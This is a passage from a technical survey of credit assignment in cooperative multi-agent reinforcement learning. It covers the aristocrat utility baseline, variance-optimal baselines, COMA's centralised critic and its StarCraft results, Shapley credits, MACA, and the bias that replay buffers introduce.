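In the earlier example, an agent's three actions earn the team 10, 8 and 0. If the agent uses a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each action, raising a parameter makes its action more likely, and the expected gradient for that parameter is the action's probability times its AU.

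| Action's team reward | AU at equal probabilities | Expected gradient | AU at probabilities 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +4 | +1.33 | +0.6 | +0.54 |
| 8 | +2 | +0.67 | −1.4 | −0.07 |
| 0 | −6 | −2.00 | −9.4 | −0.47 |

The gradient for the second-best action changes sign, and both signs are correct, because playing that action more often raises the average reward of an agent that earns 6 and lowers that of an agent that earns 9.4. The learner discards each AU after one update, so the old +2 cannot distort later updates. Raw team rewards would give the same expected gradients at both points. Although the AU keeps changing, the agent climbs the same function throughout, the team's expected return.

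### The same objective with less noise

The AU therefore gives an agent the same expected gradient as the shared reward, but with lower variance. The table shows the size of this reduction in the two-agent game. As before, both agents play each action half the time, and agent 1's only parameter is its log-odds of playing 1 (a sigmoid policy). Each middle column gives agent 1's gradient sample for one outcome, with agent 1's action listed first.

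| Subtracted from the team reward | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 0.75 | 9.19 |
| Average reward (5.5) | 2.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.63 |
| Reward if agent 1 had played 0 (WLU) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| AU's average (8 or 3) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

Agent 1 needs about 1,600 episodes with the raw reward to estimate the gradient with a standard error one tenth of its size, 290 with the average reward subtracted, and 11 with the AU. In the game with a hundred coin-tossing partners, the variance is 100 after subtracting the average reward and zero with the AU, because the AU's baseline cancels every coin's contribution to the reward.

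The third row is the wonderful life utility (WLU), whose subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action either. All difference utilities therefore give the same expected gradient. A bad default action could ruin the result for the learners in the bar experiments, but with one, a policy gradient method only needs more samples, though possibly many more.

The AU also cannot get a team out of a poor joint policy that the shared reward leads it into, such as always taking the safe reward of 5 in Boutilier's game. Foerster and colleagues prove only that COMA converges to a local maximum, and their proof requires a critic of a special form that is compatible with the policy. Wu and colleagues remark that practical critics rarely meet such conditions.

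If a baseline affects only the gradient's variance, it should help less as the number of samples grows. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this pattern for a different baseline in single-agent training. That baseline lowered the variance on every task, especially when there were few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the variances with and without it converged.

The guarantee covers the AU's average only when it serves as a baseline. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly averages the size of an agent's direct effect over the agent's policy, but uses the average to build an influence-based reward. A reward that depends on the agent's own action in this way can change what the agent learns.

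### Where the remaining noise comes from

Kuba and colleagues trace the variance of a gradient sample to three sources: the state, the other agents' actions, and the agent's own action. A baseline affects only the last. In the two-agent game, the AU leaves a variance of 0.06 that no baseline can remove, because agent 1's true gradient is 1 when its partner plays 1 and 0.5 when its partner plays 0.

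The variance of the joint action value also splits among the agents. For any ordering of the agents, each one's action changes the expected value by some amount, given the actions of those before it. These changes add up to the joint advantage, and their average variances add up to its variance. In the two-agent game, the team reward has a variance of 8.75. With agent 1 first, agent 1 accounts for 2.25 and agent 2 for 6.5. With agent 2 first, agent 2 accounts for 6.25 and agent 1 for 2.5.

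An agent's share is largest when it comes last, and its change in value is then its AU. So the variances of all the agents' AUs add up to at least the total variance. Here they are 2.5 and 6.5, or 9 in all. This inequality leads to the bound given earlier for the raw joint action value, where the excess variance can grow in proportion to the number of other agents. For the counterfactual baseline, the corresponding bound is

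$$\frac{(\varepsilon_i B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the largest size that agent $i$'s own AU can reach and $B_i$ is again the greatest length of its score. The number of agents has dropped out.

Two details weaken the theorem. It compares the counterfactual baseline with an estimate that uses agent $i$'s marginal action value and subtracts no baseline. In the two-agent game, that estimate has a variance of 7.56, so the AU's "excess" variance is negative. The proof also adds up variances over time steps as if the steps were uncorrelated, which they usually are not, so it establishes the bound for a single step but not for a whole episode.

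Even a small team can have a large $\varepsilon_i$. Kuba and colleagues give the example of an agent that can undo its partners' mistakes with one action. The agent's AU is very large for that action, and if the agent rarely takes it, the agent's own choice of action makes the gradient noisy.

### The variance-optimal baseline

The AU is not the baseline with the lowest variance. The derivation from opacity led to the term that minimises the mean square of the utility, but a gradient sample multiplies the utility by the score. Its variance therefore depends on

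$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q-b)^2\,\|\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i\|^2 \;\big|\; s,a_{-i}\big].$$

This is a quadratic in $b$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b^*(s,a_{-i}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\big[Q(s,a)\,\|\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\big[\|\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i\|^2\big]}.$$

The optimal baseline is also an average over the agent's own actions, but it weights each by its probability times the squared length of its score. Lex Weaver and Nigel Tao analysed the single-agent case in 2001. Wu and colleagues derived the form that depends on the other actions, and Kuba and colleagues derived it for teams three years later. For any other baseline, the extra variance is

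$$\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\big[\|\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i\|^2\big]\,(b-b^*)^2.$$

Suppose agent 1 now plays 1 with probability 0.2 and its partner plays 1. The reward is 10 if agent 1 plays 1 and 6 if it plays 0, so the AU subtracts 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8. Agent 1's score is 0.8 when it plays 1 and −0.2 when it plays 0. The optimal baseline is the average of the two rewards, weighted by each action's probability times its squared score, which is 9.2.

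| Agent 1 plays | Probability | Sample with the AU's 6.8 | Sample with the optimal 9.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Both columns average 0.64. Agent 1's own choice adds a variance of 0.92 with the AU and none with the optimal baseline. The optimal baseline always removes this variance for a two-action sigmoid policy, because it weights each action's value by the probability of the other action. Here that gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2.

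When both actions are equally likely, the swap changes nothing, so the AU was optimal in the earlier table. The AU moves further from optimal as the policy comes to favor one action. When agent 1 plays one of its actions only 1% of the time, the randomness in its own choice gives the AU's gradient samples a variance about 97 times the squared gradient. More generally, Wu and colleagues state that the policy-weighted average is close to optimal when an action's squared score is nearly uncorrelated with its value.

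The AU can give a gradient with higher variance than the ordinary state value does. Suppose agent 1 still plays action 1 with probability 0.2 and its partner still plays each action with probability 0.5, but the rewards are different. When the partner plays 1, agent 1's actions 1 and 0 earn 10 and 0, and when the partner plays 0, both earn 8. The optimal baseline is 8 in both cases. The AU subtracts 2 in the first case and 8 in the second, while the state value is always 5. The variance of agent 1's gradient is 3.52 with the AU and 2.08 with the state value. The AU averages over the agent's policy, so it gives little weight to the rare action, which has the largest score and affects the variance most.

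Recent papers still often treat the state value as the best baseline. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it the variance-minimising baseline, which is true only in special cases. *KL for a KL* (2026) derives the weighted formula but uses the state value as a practical substitute. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) keeps the weights in a simplified form for training language models. It assumes that the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in magnitude. A response's squared score is then proportional to its number of tokens, so the baseline becomes an average reward weighted by response length.

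For teams of language models, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves a sufficient condition for a counterfactual baseline to have lower variance than the shared reward, which it treats as the case $b=0$. By the formula for extra variance, a baseline has lower variance than $b=0$ exactly when it lies between 0 and $2b^*$, which is easy to satisfy if rewards are never negative. It is harder to have lower variance than the average-reward baseline, and the AU does not in the game above.

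### What the optimal baseline achieved in experiments

Computing $b^*$ exactly requires the length of the score for every action, and in a neural network the score may have around 10,000 components. Kuba and colleagues therefore measure the score with respect to the network's final outputs, of which there are often only about ten. For a softmax policy, the weight on an action is then proportional to

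$$\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,\Big(1+\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid s)^2-2\,\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\Big),$$

and the baseline costs little more than the AU's.

In their numerical example, an agent has three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values 2, 1 and 100. The AU's baseline is 11.7. The optimal baseline is about 43.7 because it gives the most likely action a weight of 0.14 instead of 0.8. The variance is about 1,320 with no baseline, 1,015 with the AU's and 673 with the optimal one, so the AU achieves slightly less than half of the possible reduction. With three actions, unlike two, even the best baseline leaves some noise from the agent's own choice.

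Kuba and colleagues then trained teams in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where each agent controls one unit in a small battle, and in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where the agents control different parts of one simulated robot. They ran each method five times per task. On three easy StarCraft maps, COMA learned more steadily and got more reward with the optimal baseline than with its own. This is the cleanest comparison because the two baselines differ only in the weights used in the average.

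The larger gains came from adding the optimal baseline to a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. On one hard map, the share of battles won rose from zero to 90%. The standard deviation of the gradient's length fell by two thirds on a map with three agents and by 3 to 9% on the four robot tasks.

These figures are limited evidence about the AU. As Kuba and colleagues write it, the ordinary PPO objective gives every agent the same joint advantage, with no counterfactual baseline, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of giving each agent its own baseline from the benefit of the optimal weights. They also ran PPO without generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO normally uses to blend rewards with value estimates over several steps, because GAE relies on a state value and their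 method needs a joint action value. The PPO that won no battles was therefore weaker than the version people normally use.

Lower variance also does not guarantee faster learning. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), a theoretical paper on parallel learners with a common policy, confirms that the score-weighted baseline minimises the variance at a fixed policy. It also shows that, over a limited number of updates, learning with this baseline can be slower and less stable than with the ordinary value baseline. A variance calculation describes only one update, and each update in training changes the policy that generates the next samples. The AU's failure to minimise variance is therefore a weaker objection to it than it first appears.

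### The dispute over action-dependent baselines

Researchers had already argued about whether such baselines help in practice for single agents. A robot with several joints resembles a team if its policy chooses each joint's movement independently. Wu and colleagues gave each component of the action its own baseline, which could depend on all the other components. They used either the policy-weighted average value, as the AU does, or the value of the average action, the mean-field shortcut that Wolpert and Tumer had taken. The two baselines performed about equally well.

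Wu and colleagues found that policies for simulated walking robots and a 30-dimensional robot hand learned faster with these baselines than with one that used only the state. They also tried an artificial single-step task in which the policy had to match a target vector. Learning was no faster with 12 dimensions, 9% faster with 100 and 11% faster with 2,000. The gain at 2,000 dimensions is modest, given that an exact baseline would cancel the noise from the other 1,999 components, but their baseline was linear and the reward was quadratic.

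Their one multi-agent test had two agents, each of which knew the other's goal and had to communicate it. A baseline that used both agents' states and actions sped up training considerably. The baseline it replaced used only one agent's state and action, so the extra state information may explain some or all of the gain.

Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, doubted that such gains came from lower variance. They too split the variance of the gradient into parts, but used the raw return instead of an exact action value. The three parts come from the states visited, the action chosen, and everything that happens afterwards. Making the baseline depend on the action can reduce only the part due to the action.

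On a simulated humanoid and a running robot, later events contributed much more noise than the action did once a state baseline was in place, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would hardly have helped. GAE reduced the noise from later events enough for a perfect action-dependent baseline to make a difference, but a learned one did no better than a learned state baseline. Both learned baselines were poor approximations of the exact functions.

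Tucker and colleagues then examined the code behind three earlier methods that had reported large gains:

- **Q-Prop** rescaled one part of its gradient but not the correction term that was supposed to keep it unbiased. With both parts rescaled, it performed about as well as the standard method it had beaten.
- **Stein control variates** appeared to cut the variance by as much as six orders of magnitude because the value function in the comparison fitted poorly. Adding a plain state baseline cut it about as much. The code also fitted the baseline to the same batch of data it was then applied to, which biases the gradient.
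- **LAX** had a bug that gave the two methods under comparison different advantage estimates, and its code measured the variance of a gradient that neither method used. After corrections, its advantage in the continuous-control test disappeared.

Wu and colleagues had not yet released their code, so this audit neither confirms nor explains their results. The methods that Tucker and colleagues did examine also differ from the AU, because their baselines depend on the agent's own action and need a correction term to remove the resulting bias.

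The variance measurements matter more for teams than the bugs do. The AU can remove much of the noise from the joint action, which includes what an agent's partners do at the same step. The AU at the current step can't remove the noise from later events, including the partners' later actions. A larger team adds to both kinds of noise. A critic that replaces the observed return with an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ removes the later noise but introduces bias wherever the estimate is wrong. Kuba and colleagues assume an exact critic throughout their theory, so their calculations leave out the later noise, which was the largest part of the variance on the robots that Tucker and colleagues tested with raw returns.

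Tucker and colleagues expected action-dependent baselines to help most where a single action can decide the outcome, as when one step takes an agent over a cliff. Cooperative tasks may have many such moments. But to help there, the critic must accurately estimate the value of actions the agent did not take, and learned approximations were not accurate enough even with one agent.

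## COMA: computing the baseline with a centralised critic

Computing the aristocrat utility (AU) requires the team reward for actions that the agent did not take. Wolpert and Tumer could calculate these rewards because they had written the reward formula themselves. A designer with only a simulator has to return it to an exact earlier moment and replay that moment for every alternative action of every agent. StarCraft, the combat game on which Foerster and colleagues tested their method, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), does not allow this. COMA instead learns a centralised critic from ordinary play and uses the critic's estimates for the actions that the agents did not take.

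### The algorithm

COMA repeats one cycle throughout training:

1. The agents play a few complete episodes with their current policies. A team of five plays six episodes per cycle.
2. The learner computes a target value for every time step from the rewards that followed it.
3. The learner moves the critic towards these targets, one time step at a time, starting from the end of the episodes.
4. For each agent at each step, the critic takes in the state and the other agents' actions, and outputs a value for every action the agent could have chosen.
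5. The learner averages those values under the agent's policy and subtracts the average from the value of the action the agent took.
6. The learner multiplies each of these advantages by the agent's score, adds up the results over all time steps, and updates the policies once. It then discards the episodes.

The targets in step 2 come from a method called TD($\lambda$). It starts from $m$-step returns, each of which adds up the next $m$ rewards and then relies on the critic for everything after them:

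$$G_t^{(m)}=\sum_{l=1}^{m}\gamma^{\,l-1}r_{t+l}+\gamma^{m}\,\hat Q_{t+m},\qquad y_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{m-1}G_t^{(m)}.$$

With $\lambda=0$, the target $y_t$ uses one reward and the critic's estimate of the return after it. With $\lambda=1$, it is the full return the team received, which is unbiased but noisy. Foerster and colleagues found that performance depended on $\lambda$ more than on any other setting, and they used 0.8. The estimates $\hat Q$ in the targets come from an older copy of the critic, so the targets do not change with every update.

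In the two-agent game, if agent 2 plays 1, an accurate critic outputs 6 and 10 for agent 1's two actions, and steps 4 and 5 give the familiar AUs of −2 and +2. If both outputs were 3 too high, their average would be too, and the advantages would stay the same, because only the differences between the values of an agent's own actions matter.

The agents share one policy network, which has a memory of what the agent has observed and takes the agent's identity as an input. Each policy includes a random choice among all actions, made with a probability that falls from 50% to 2% over 750 episodes. Early in training, an agent's advantage therefore often depends on its partners' random actions.

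### Why the critic has so few outputs

Value networks usually have one output per action. For a team, that would mean one output per joint action, or $|A|^n$ outputs for $n$ agents with $|A|$ actions each. Five agents with ten actions each would need 100,000 outputs, and almost none of them would receive training data.

The AU holds the other agents' actions fixed, so at any given step it needs only $|A|$ of these values for agent $i$. COMA therefore gives the critic the other agents' actions as input. In the example, the four partners' actions take up 40 input numbers, and the network has ten outputs, one for each of agent $i$'s actions. A single pass through the network produces all the values needed for one agent's advantage, and the input grows only linearly with the number of agents.

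The critic is still trained only on the actions the agents took. At each step, one of its ten outputs has a training target, and the other nine are extrapolations from similar situations. The estimates are therefore least reliable for actions the agents rarely try.

### What the convergence lemma assumes

Foerster and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

$$\liminf_{k}\;\|\nabla J\| = 0 \quad\text{with probability 1,}$$

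where $k$ counts the updates. In other words, the gradient keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero, as it would near a local maximum. Once the baseline has dropped out of the expected gradient, the agents' separate scores add up to the score of the joint policy, which leaves the gradient of an ordinary single-agent actor-critic method. Konda and Tsitsiklis had already proved that such methods converge.

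Their result requires a differentiable policy that changes much more slowly than the critic, so that the critic can track it. The critic must also be compatible with the policy, which roughly means that it is a linear function of features that include the policy's score. This prevents the critic's errors from biasing the gradient. COMA's lemma also assumes $\lambda=1$.

The version tested on StarCraft used $\lambda=0.8$ and a critic with several nonlinear layers. The critic and the policies had the same learning rate, although the critic received many more updates. The lemma therefore shows that the idea is sound in an idealised case, but it does not guarantee anything about the system in the experiment.

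### The StarCraft experiment

In each battle, a team of learning agents, each controlling one unit, fought an equal team controlled by the game's built-in AI. On the four maps, each side had three marines, five marines, five wraiths, or two dragoons and three zealots. Agents could move, attack a chosen enemy, stop or do nothing.

Foerster and colleagues made the task harder than earlier StarCraft tests by letting each agent see only as far as its unit could shoot. An agent could no longer order an attack on a distant enemy and rely on the game's built-in pathfinding to reach it, and it could not tell a dead enemy from one out of range. A simple scripted strategy, in which the units advance and attack one enemy at a time, won 98% of the five-marine battles with a full view of the map but only 66% with the restricted view.

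The team reward was the damage dealt minus half the damage taken, plus 10 points for each kill and at least 200 for winning. Foerster and colleagues trained every method 35 times on each map. The table gives mean win rates at the end of training, in per cent.

| Method | 3 marines | 5 marines | 5 wraiths | 2 dragoons, 3 zealots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted strategy | 35 | 66 | 70 | 63 |
| Separate critics, state values | 47 | 63 | 18 | 27 |
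| Separate critics, action values | 56 | 58 | 57 | 19 |
| Centralised critic, state values only | 83 | 67 | 65 | 36 |
| Centralised action values, state-value baseline | 83 | 71 | 76 | 39 |
| COMA | 87 | 81 | 82 | 47 |

The methods with separate critics test centralisation, because each critic receives only one agent's history. The method that learns only state values tests whether the critic needs the agents' actions as input. The method in the second-last row tests the counterfactual baseline, because it has the same kind of critic as COMA but subtracts a separately learned state value.

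Most of the improvement comes from centralising the critic. Win rates rise by 13 to 27 points between the third row and the fifth. The counterfactual baseline then adds 4 points with three marines, 10 with five, and 6 and 8 on the last two maps. The 95% margins on these gains, calculated from the published confidence intervals, are about 6, 10, 3 and 7 points, so the gain is clear on the last two maps, borderline with five marines and uncertain with three.

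The last comparison also changes slightly more than just the baseline. COMA takes both the action's value and the average from one network, so some of the network's errors cancel. Errors in a separately learned state value don't cancel this way, so they add noise.

On the map with dragoons and zealots, the average COMA team did worse than the scripted strategy. The best of the 35 runs there won 65% of its battles, compared with at least 95% for the best runs on the other maps. Foerster and colleagues also tried critics with a separate component for each agent. They concluded that the difficulty of exploring as a team limited COMA's scaling more than the centralised critic did.

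### Why a centralised critic helped

The large gain from centralisation is surprising because, in theory, a centralised critic has no such advantage. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove that exact separate critics and an exact centralised critic that sees all the agents' histories give every agent the same expected gradient. A separate critic learns the agent's marginal action value, so its gradient samples are no noisier than a centralised critic's, and Kuba and colleagues found the same. In the two-agent game, exact marginal action values would remove the little noise that remains even with the AU.

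But marginal action values are harder to learn, because they change whenever the partners' policies change. If agent 2 goes from playing 1 half the time to 90% of the time, the values of agent 1's actions move from 7 and 4 to 9.4 and 5.6, while the four joint values, 10, 4, 6 and 2, do not change. In longer tasks the joint values also depend on what the agents will do later, but a centralised critic at least receives the partners' current actions as input. This is the most likely reason for COMA's large lead over separate critics, although the separate critics in that experiment also shared layers with the policy network, which may have hurt their performance.

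### The objection to critics that see only the state

COMA's critic takes as input the true state and the current observation of the agent it is evaluating, while the agents choose actions from their histories. Amato warns about this mismatch. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) had made the same argument for single agents.

The error enters COMA's convergence proof where it writes the joint policy as

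$$\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_i\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i),$$

with $h_i$ for agent $i$'s history. The left side depends on the state and the right side on what the agents remember. Lyu and colleagues point out that the argument holds only when the agents can observe the state.

Their main example is Dec-Tiger, a standard problem in which two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Listening gives the team a reward of −2, and each agent then hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 85%. If both agents open the safe door the team receives 20, if both open the tiger's door it loses 50, and if they open different doors it loses 100. Suppose both agents listen twice and then each opens the door that seems safer, choosing at random when the evidence is even.

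At the start, this plan is worth −16.175, because the two rounds of listening lose 4 and opening the doors loses another 12.175 on average. A state-based critic's input includes the tiger's location but not how many times the agents have listened. Two thirds of these inputs are followed by listening and one third by opening a door, so the critic estimates the value of listening as if the agents would listen three times on average, which gives −18.175.

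The gap becomes much larger later on. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, they are almost certain to open the correct door, so listening once more is worth about 18. (Lyu and colleagues give 19.93, which leaves out the cost of listening.) The critic's estimate is still −18.175 because it does not depend on what the agents have heard, so it cannot reflect the benefit of gathering information. Amato expects agents trained this way to open a door at once, without listening first.

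Even a state-based critic that is right on average adds noise. Lyu and colleagues describe a barista who doesn't know whether a customer wants coffee or tea, and earns +1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. If both preferences are equally likely, serving tea has an expected value of 0. A critic that takes the customer's preference as input values tea at +1 or −1, but the barista can't act on that difference.

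The bias comes from the action value, not from the counterfactual baseline that COMA subtracts from it. A critic that takes both the histories and the state as input removes the bias, because its values average to the correct history value. In theory, this critic has the highest variance of the unbiased critics, but Lyu and colleagues found that it usually performed best in practice, since the state makes the values easier to learn.

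The objection matters most on tasks where agents have to gather information before acting. Amato considers the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), now the usual benchmark, nearly fully observable, and state-based critics can do well there. Across a wide range of popular benchmarks, Lyu and colleagues found no significant differences between types of critic on most tasks. The battles in COMA's original experiment severely restricted each agent's view, so its critic was probably biased. The experiment didn't include a centralised critic that saw histories, so it can't show how much the bias affected performance.

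### What changing one agent at a time misses

The other common criticism concerns the counterfactual itself. Suppose the team receives 1 if at least one of two agents acts, and both act. If agent 1 had stayed idle, the reward would still have been 1, so its AU is $1-1=0$. The same is true of agent 2, so neither agent gets any credit for the team's success.

Zero is the right value for a policy gradient in that case. Agent 1 could not have changed the result, so the sample should not change its policy. Agent 1 gets its credit from the episodes in which agent 2 is idle. If both agents act half the time, agent 1's AU in those episodes is +0.5 for acting and −0.5 for idling. Over all episodes, its gradient samples have the correct mean of 0.125 and a variance of about 0.016.

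The ordinary state value in this game is 0.75. Subtracting it instead leaves the expected gradient at 0.125 but doubles the variance to 0.031. Each agent then receives a credit of +0.25 when both act, which may look fairer, but the extra credit only adds noise.

Considering changes by only one agent at a time is a bigger problem when several agents have to change together. Lyu and colleagues test this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each have three actions. The team receives 11 if both choose the first action and 5 if both choose the third. If only one agent then switches from the third action to the first, the team receives 0, so the AU discourages the switch. Lyu and colleagues trained agents 50 times with separate critics and 50 times with a centralised critic (without the counterfactual baseline). Agents trained with either method settled on the joint action worth 5, although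 the centralised critic had learned that 11 was available. As in Boutilier's game, COMA's baseline could not have changed this result on average.

### Shapley credits

One response is to ask what would have happened if whole groups of agents had acted differently. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint profit. Let $a^{S}$ be the joint action after a default has replaced the actions of every agent in group $S$. Agent $i$'s credit is

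$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{n-1}{k-1}^{-1}\sum_{S\ni i,\;|S|=k}\Big[Q(s,a^{S\setminus\{i\}})-Q(s,a^{S})\Big].$$

Each bracket measures how much the value falls when the default replaces agent $i$'s action, after it has already replaced the actions of a group of other agents. The formula averages these falls over groups of each size, then over sizes. The table compares two games in which both agents act, the team receives 1, and the default is to stay idle.

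| Condition for the reward | Loss if one agent idles | Loss if both idle | Shapley credit of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one agent acts | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both agents act | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The credits always add up to the difference between what the team achieved and what it would have achieved with every agent taking the default action. One-agent counterfactuals add up to 0 in the first game and 2 in the second.

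An agent that follows its Shapley credit can keep acting when the team would be better off if it stopped. Suppose that one agent is enough, but each agent that acts reduces the team's reward by 0.3. The team receives 0.4 when both agents act and 0.7 when only one does. The Shapley credit for acting is still the average of −0.3 and 0.7, or +0.2, compared with 0 for staying idle, so both agents keep acting. In Wolpert and Tumer's terms, the Shapley credit is not factored, while the difference utilities, including the AU, are.

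The guarantee for baselines does not cover this method either, because the credits determine what the agents learn to do. Li and colleagues train each agent's own action values to match its Shapley credits, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest value.

Calculating the credits exactly takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues describe the amount as factorial in the number of agents, which is the number of orders in which they could join, but the formula above needs $2^{n-1}$ groups for each agent, or 128 in a team of eight. Instead of using every group, Li and colleagues sample five per agent at each time step, and they found that four were enough on one map. With sampling, the credits no longer add up exactly to the total.

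Li and colleagues tested the method on six SMAC maps. With three stalkers and five zealots on each side, it won 90% of battles, compared with 3% for COMA and 80% for the best other method. On a harder version with an extra enemy zealot, it won 20% and no other method won more than 5%. On a map where each side also had a colossus, a powerful unit that every agent should attack first, it won 60%, compared with 90% for QMIX, which learns the joint value as a combination of the agents' own values. They suggest that individual skill matters more than cooperation on that map.

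Comparing Li and colleagues' method with COMA is a poor test of the Shapley formula, because their method also uses a different learning rule and a replay buffer. Their ablation is more informative because it replaces the Shapley credit with a one-agent counterfactual and keeps the rest of the method. The Shapley version did better on two maps and lost its advantage on the third, with less variation between runs. All three maps were easy, so the ablation does not show that considering groups of agents explains the method's large leads on hard maps.

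*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) applies the Shapley value to actions at different times, rather than to different agents.

### Multi-level advantages

Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, bring groups into the baseline and leave the policy gradient otherwise unchanged. For any group $G_i$ that includes agent $i$, they average the joint action value over the actions of everyone in the group:

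$$b_i^{G}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{a_j\sim\pi_j,\;j\in G_i}\big[Q(s,a)\big].$$

MACA averages the critic's value over the actions of a group of agents. If the group is agent $i$ alone, the result is COMA's baseline, and if it is the whole team, the result is the state value. MACA uses a weighted sum of these two and a third baseline, whose group contains the agents most closely related to agent $i$ at that moment. All three average over agent $i$'s own action, so the expected gradient stays the same. With an exact critic, MACA could therefore reduce noise but could not move a team away from the joint action with reward 5 in the Climb Game.

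MACA has more components than COMA. Its critic is a transformer, a network that computes weights for how relevant each agent's observation is to every other's. Agents whose weight passes a threshold join the group. A separate evolutionary search adjusts the weights on the three baselines, favouring baseline weights that lead to larger improvements in the team's return.

To avoid evaluating many joint actions, Zhao and Xie feed the agents' action probabilities into a final linear layer. Because the layer is linear, the value of the average action equals the average value of the actions, which is the condition that made Wolpert and Tumer's mean-field shortcut exact. But the layer sums separate contributions from each agent's action, so it cannot represent a game in which either agent alone is enough to earn the reward. Replacing it with a more flexible network did not improve the results.

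In tests with five runs per task, MACA's clearest gains were on SMACv2, a much more random version of the SMAC benchmark. It won 63% to 79% of battles on six tasks, while MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent form of PPO with a state-value baseline, won 40% to 57%. On the older SMAC maps, the two methods often had similar results.

Zhao and Xie then removed baselines from MACA on two tasks, one from each benchmark:

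| Baselines used | 5 marines against 6 (SMAC) | 10 protoss units a side (SMACv2) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 87.0% | 75.8% |
| Without the related group | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| Without the individual agent | 78.1% | 61.9% |
| Without the whole team | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| Whole team only | 79.2% | 55.8% |
| Related group only | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| Individual agent only | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The related group adds 12 points on one task and 23 on the other. This is better evidence for using groups than the comparison with MAPPO, because every row uses the same critic. COMA's individual baseline also helps as part of the mixture, but it almost never wins on its own.

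The variance theory does not predict such a collapse. With an exact critic, the individual and whole-team baselines give the same expected gradient, so their noise would have to differ enormously to explain the gap between 0.3% and 55.8%. Errors in the learned critic are a more likely cause, but the ablation did not measure them.

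## Training on data from older policies

COMA learns from a few episodes and then discards them, which is wasteful when new experience takes a lot of time or computation to collect. This is true of language models, which generate text one token at a time. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* that standard training of these models still discards each batch of responses after one round of updates. Value-based methods such as QMIX keep their old data and need far less data overall. Vasilev, Peng and colleagues (2021) report in *Semi-On-Policy Training for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that one benchmark comparison gave policy gradient methods ten times as much data as value-based methods.

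With a replay buffer, the learner can use each episode many times, but the episodes come from older policies $\beta_i$ rather than the current policies $\pi_i$. This causes different problems for the actor and the critic. The actor needs an average over the current team's behavior, and the critic has to estimate the current team's returns from those older episodes.

### Why the baseline stops cancelling

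The proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged assumes that the agent's own action came from its current policy. If the action came from $\beta_i$ instead, the baseline adds this term to the expected gradient:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,b(s,a_{-i})\sum_{a_i}\beta_i(a_i\mid s)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\Big].$$

The inner sum is the average score of the stored actions. It is zero when $\beta_i=\pi_i$, but usually not otherwise.

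Suppose agent 1 in the two-agent game now plays action 1 with probability 0.2, but the buffer holds data from when it played both actions equally often. Agent 2 has played at random throughout. Agent 1's marginal action values are 7 and 4, so its true gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.48.

| Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays | Score | Sample with raw reward | Sample with the AU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 2.56 |
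| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.28 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.08 |
| Average over the buffer | | | 2.40 | 1.02 |
| Average under the current policies | | | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Replay makes the gradient five times too large with the raw reward and about twice too large with the aristocrat utility (AU). Both gradients have the right sign in this example, where the buffer contains plenty of the better action. But a learning agent has probably played the better action less often in the past. If agent 1 used to play 1 only 5% of the time, the gradient is −0.48 with the raw reward, which is the right size but has the wrong sign, and +0.21 with the AU.

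When an agent has two actions, the AU of a sample always has the right sign for the partner's stored action. With three or more actions, replay can reverse the gradient for one of them even with the AU. For example, if the agent whose actions earn 10, 8 and 0 now chooses uniformly at random, but its stored actions were drawn with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the gradient for the second action is −1.03 instead of +0.67.

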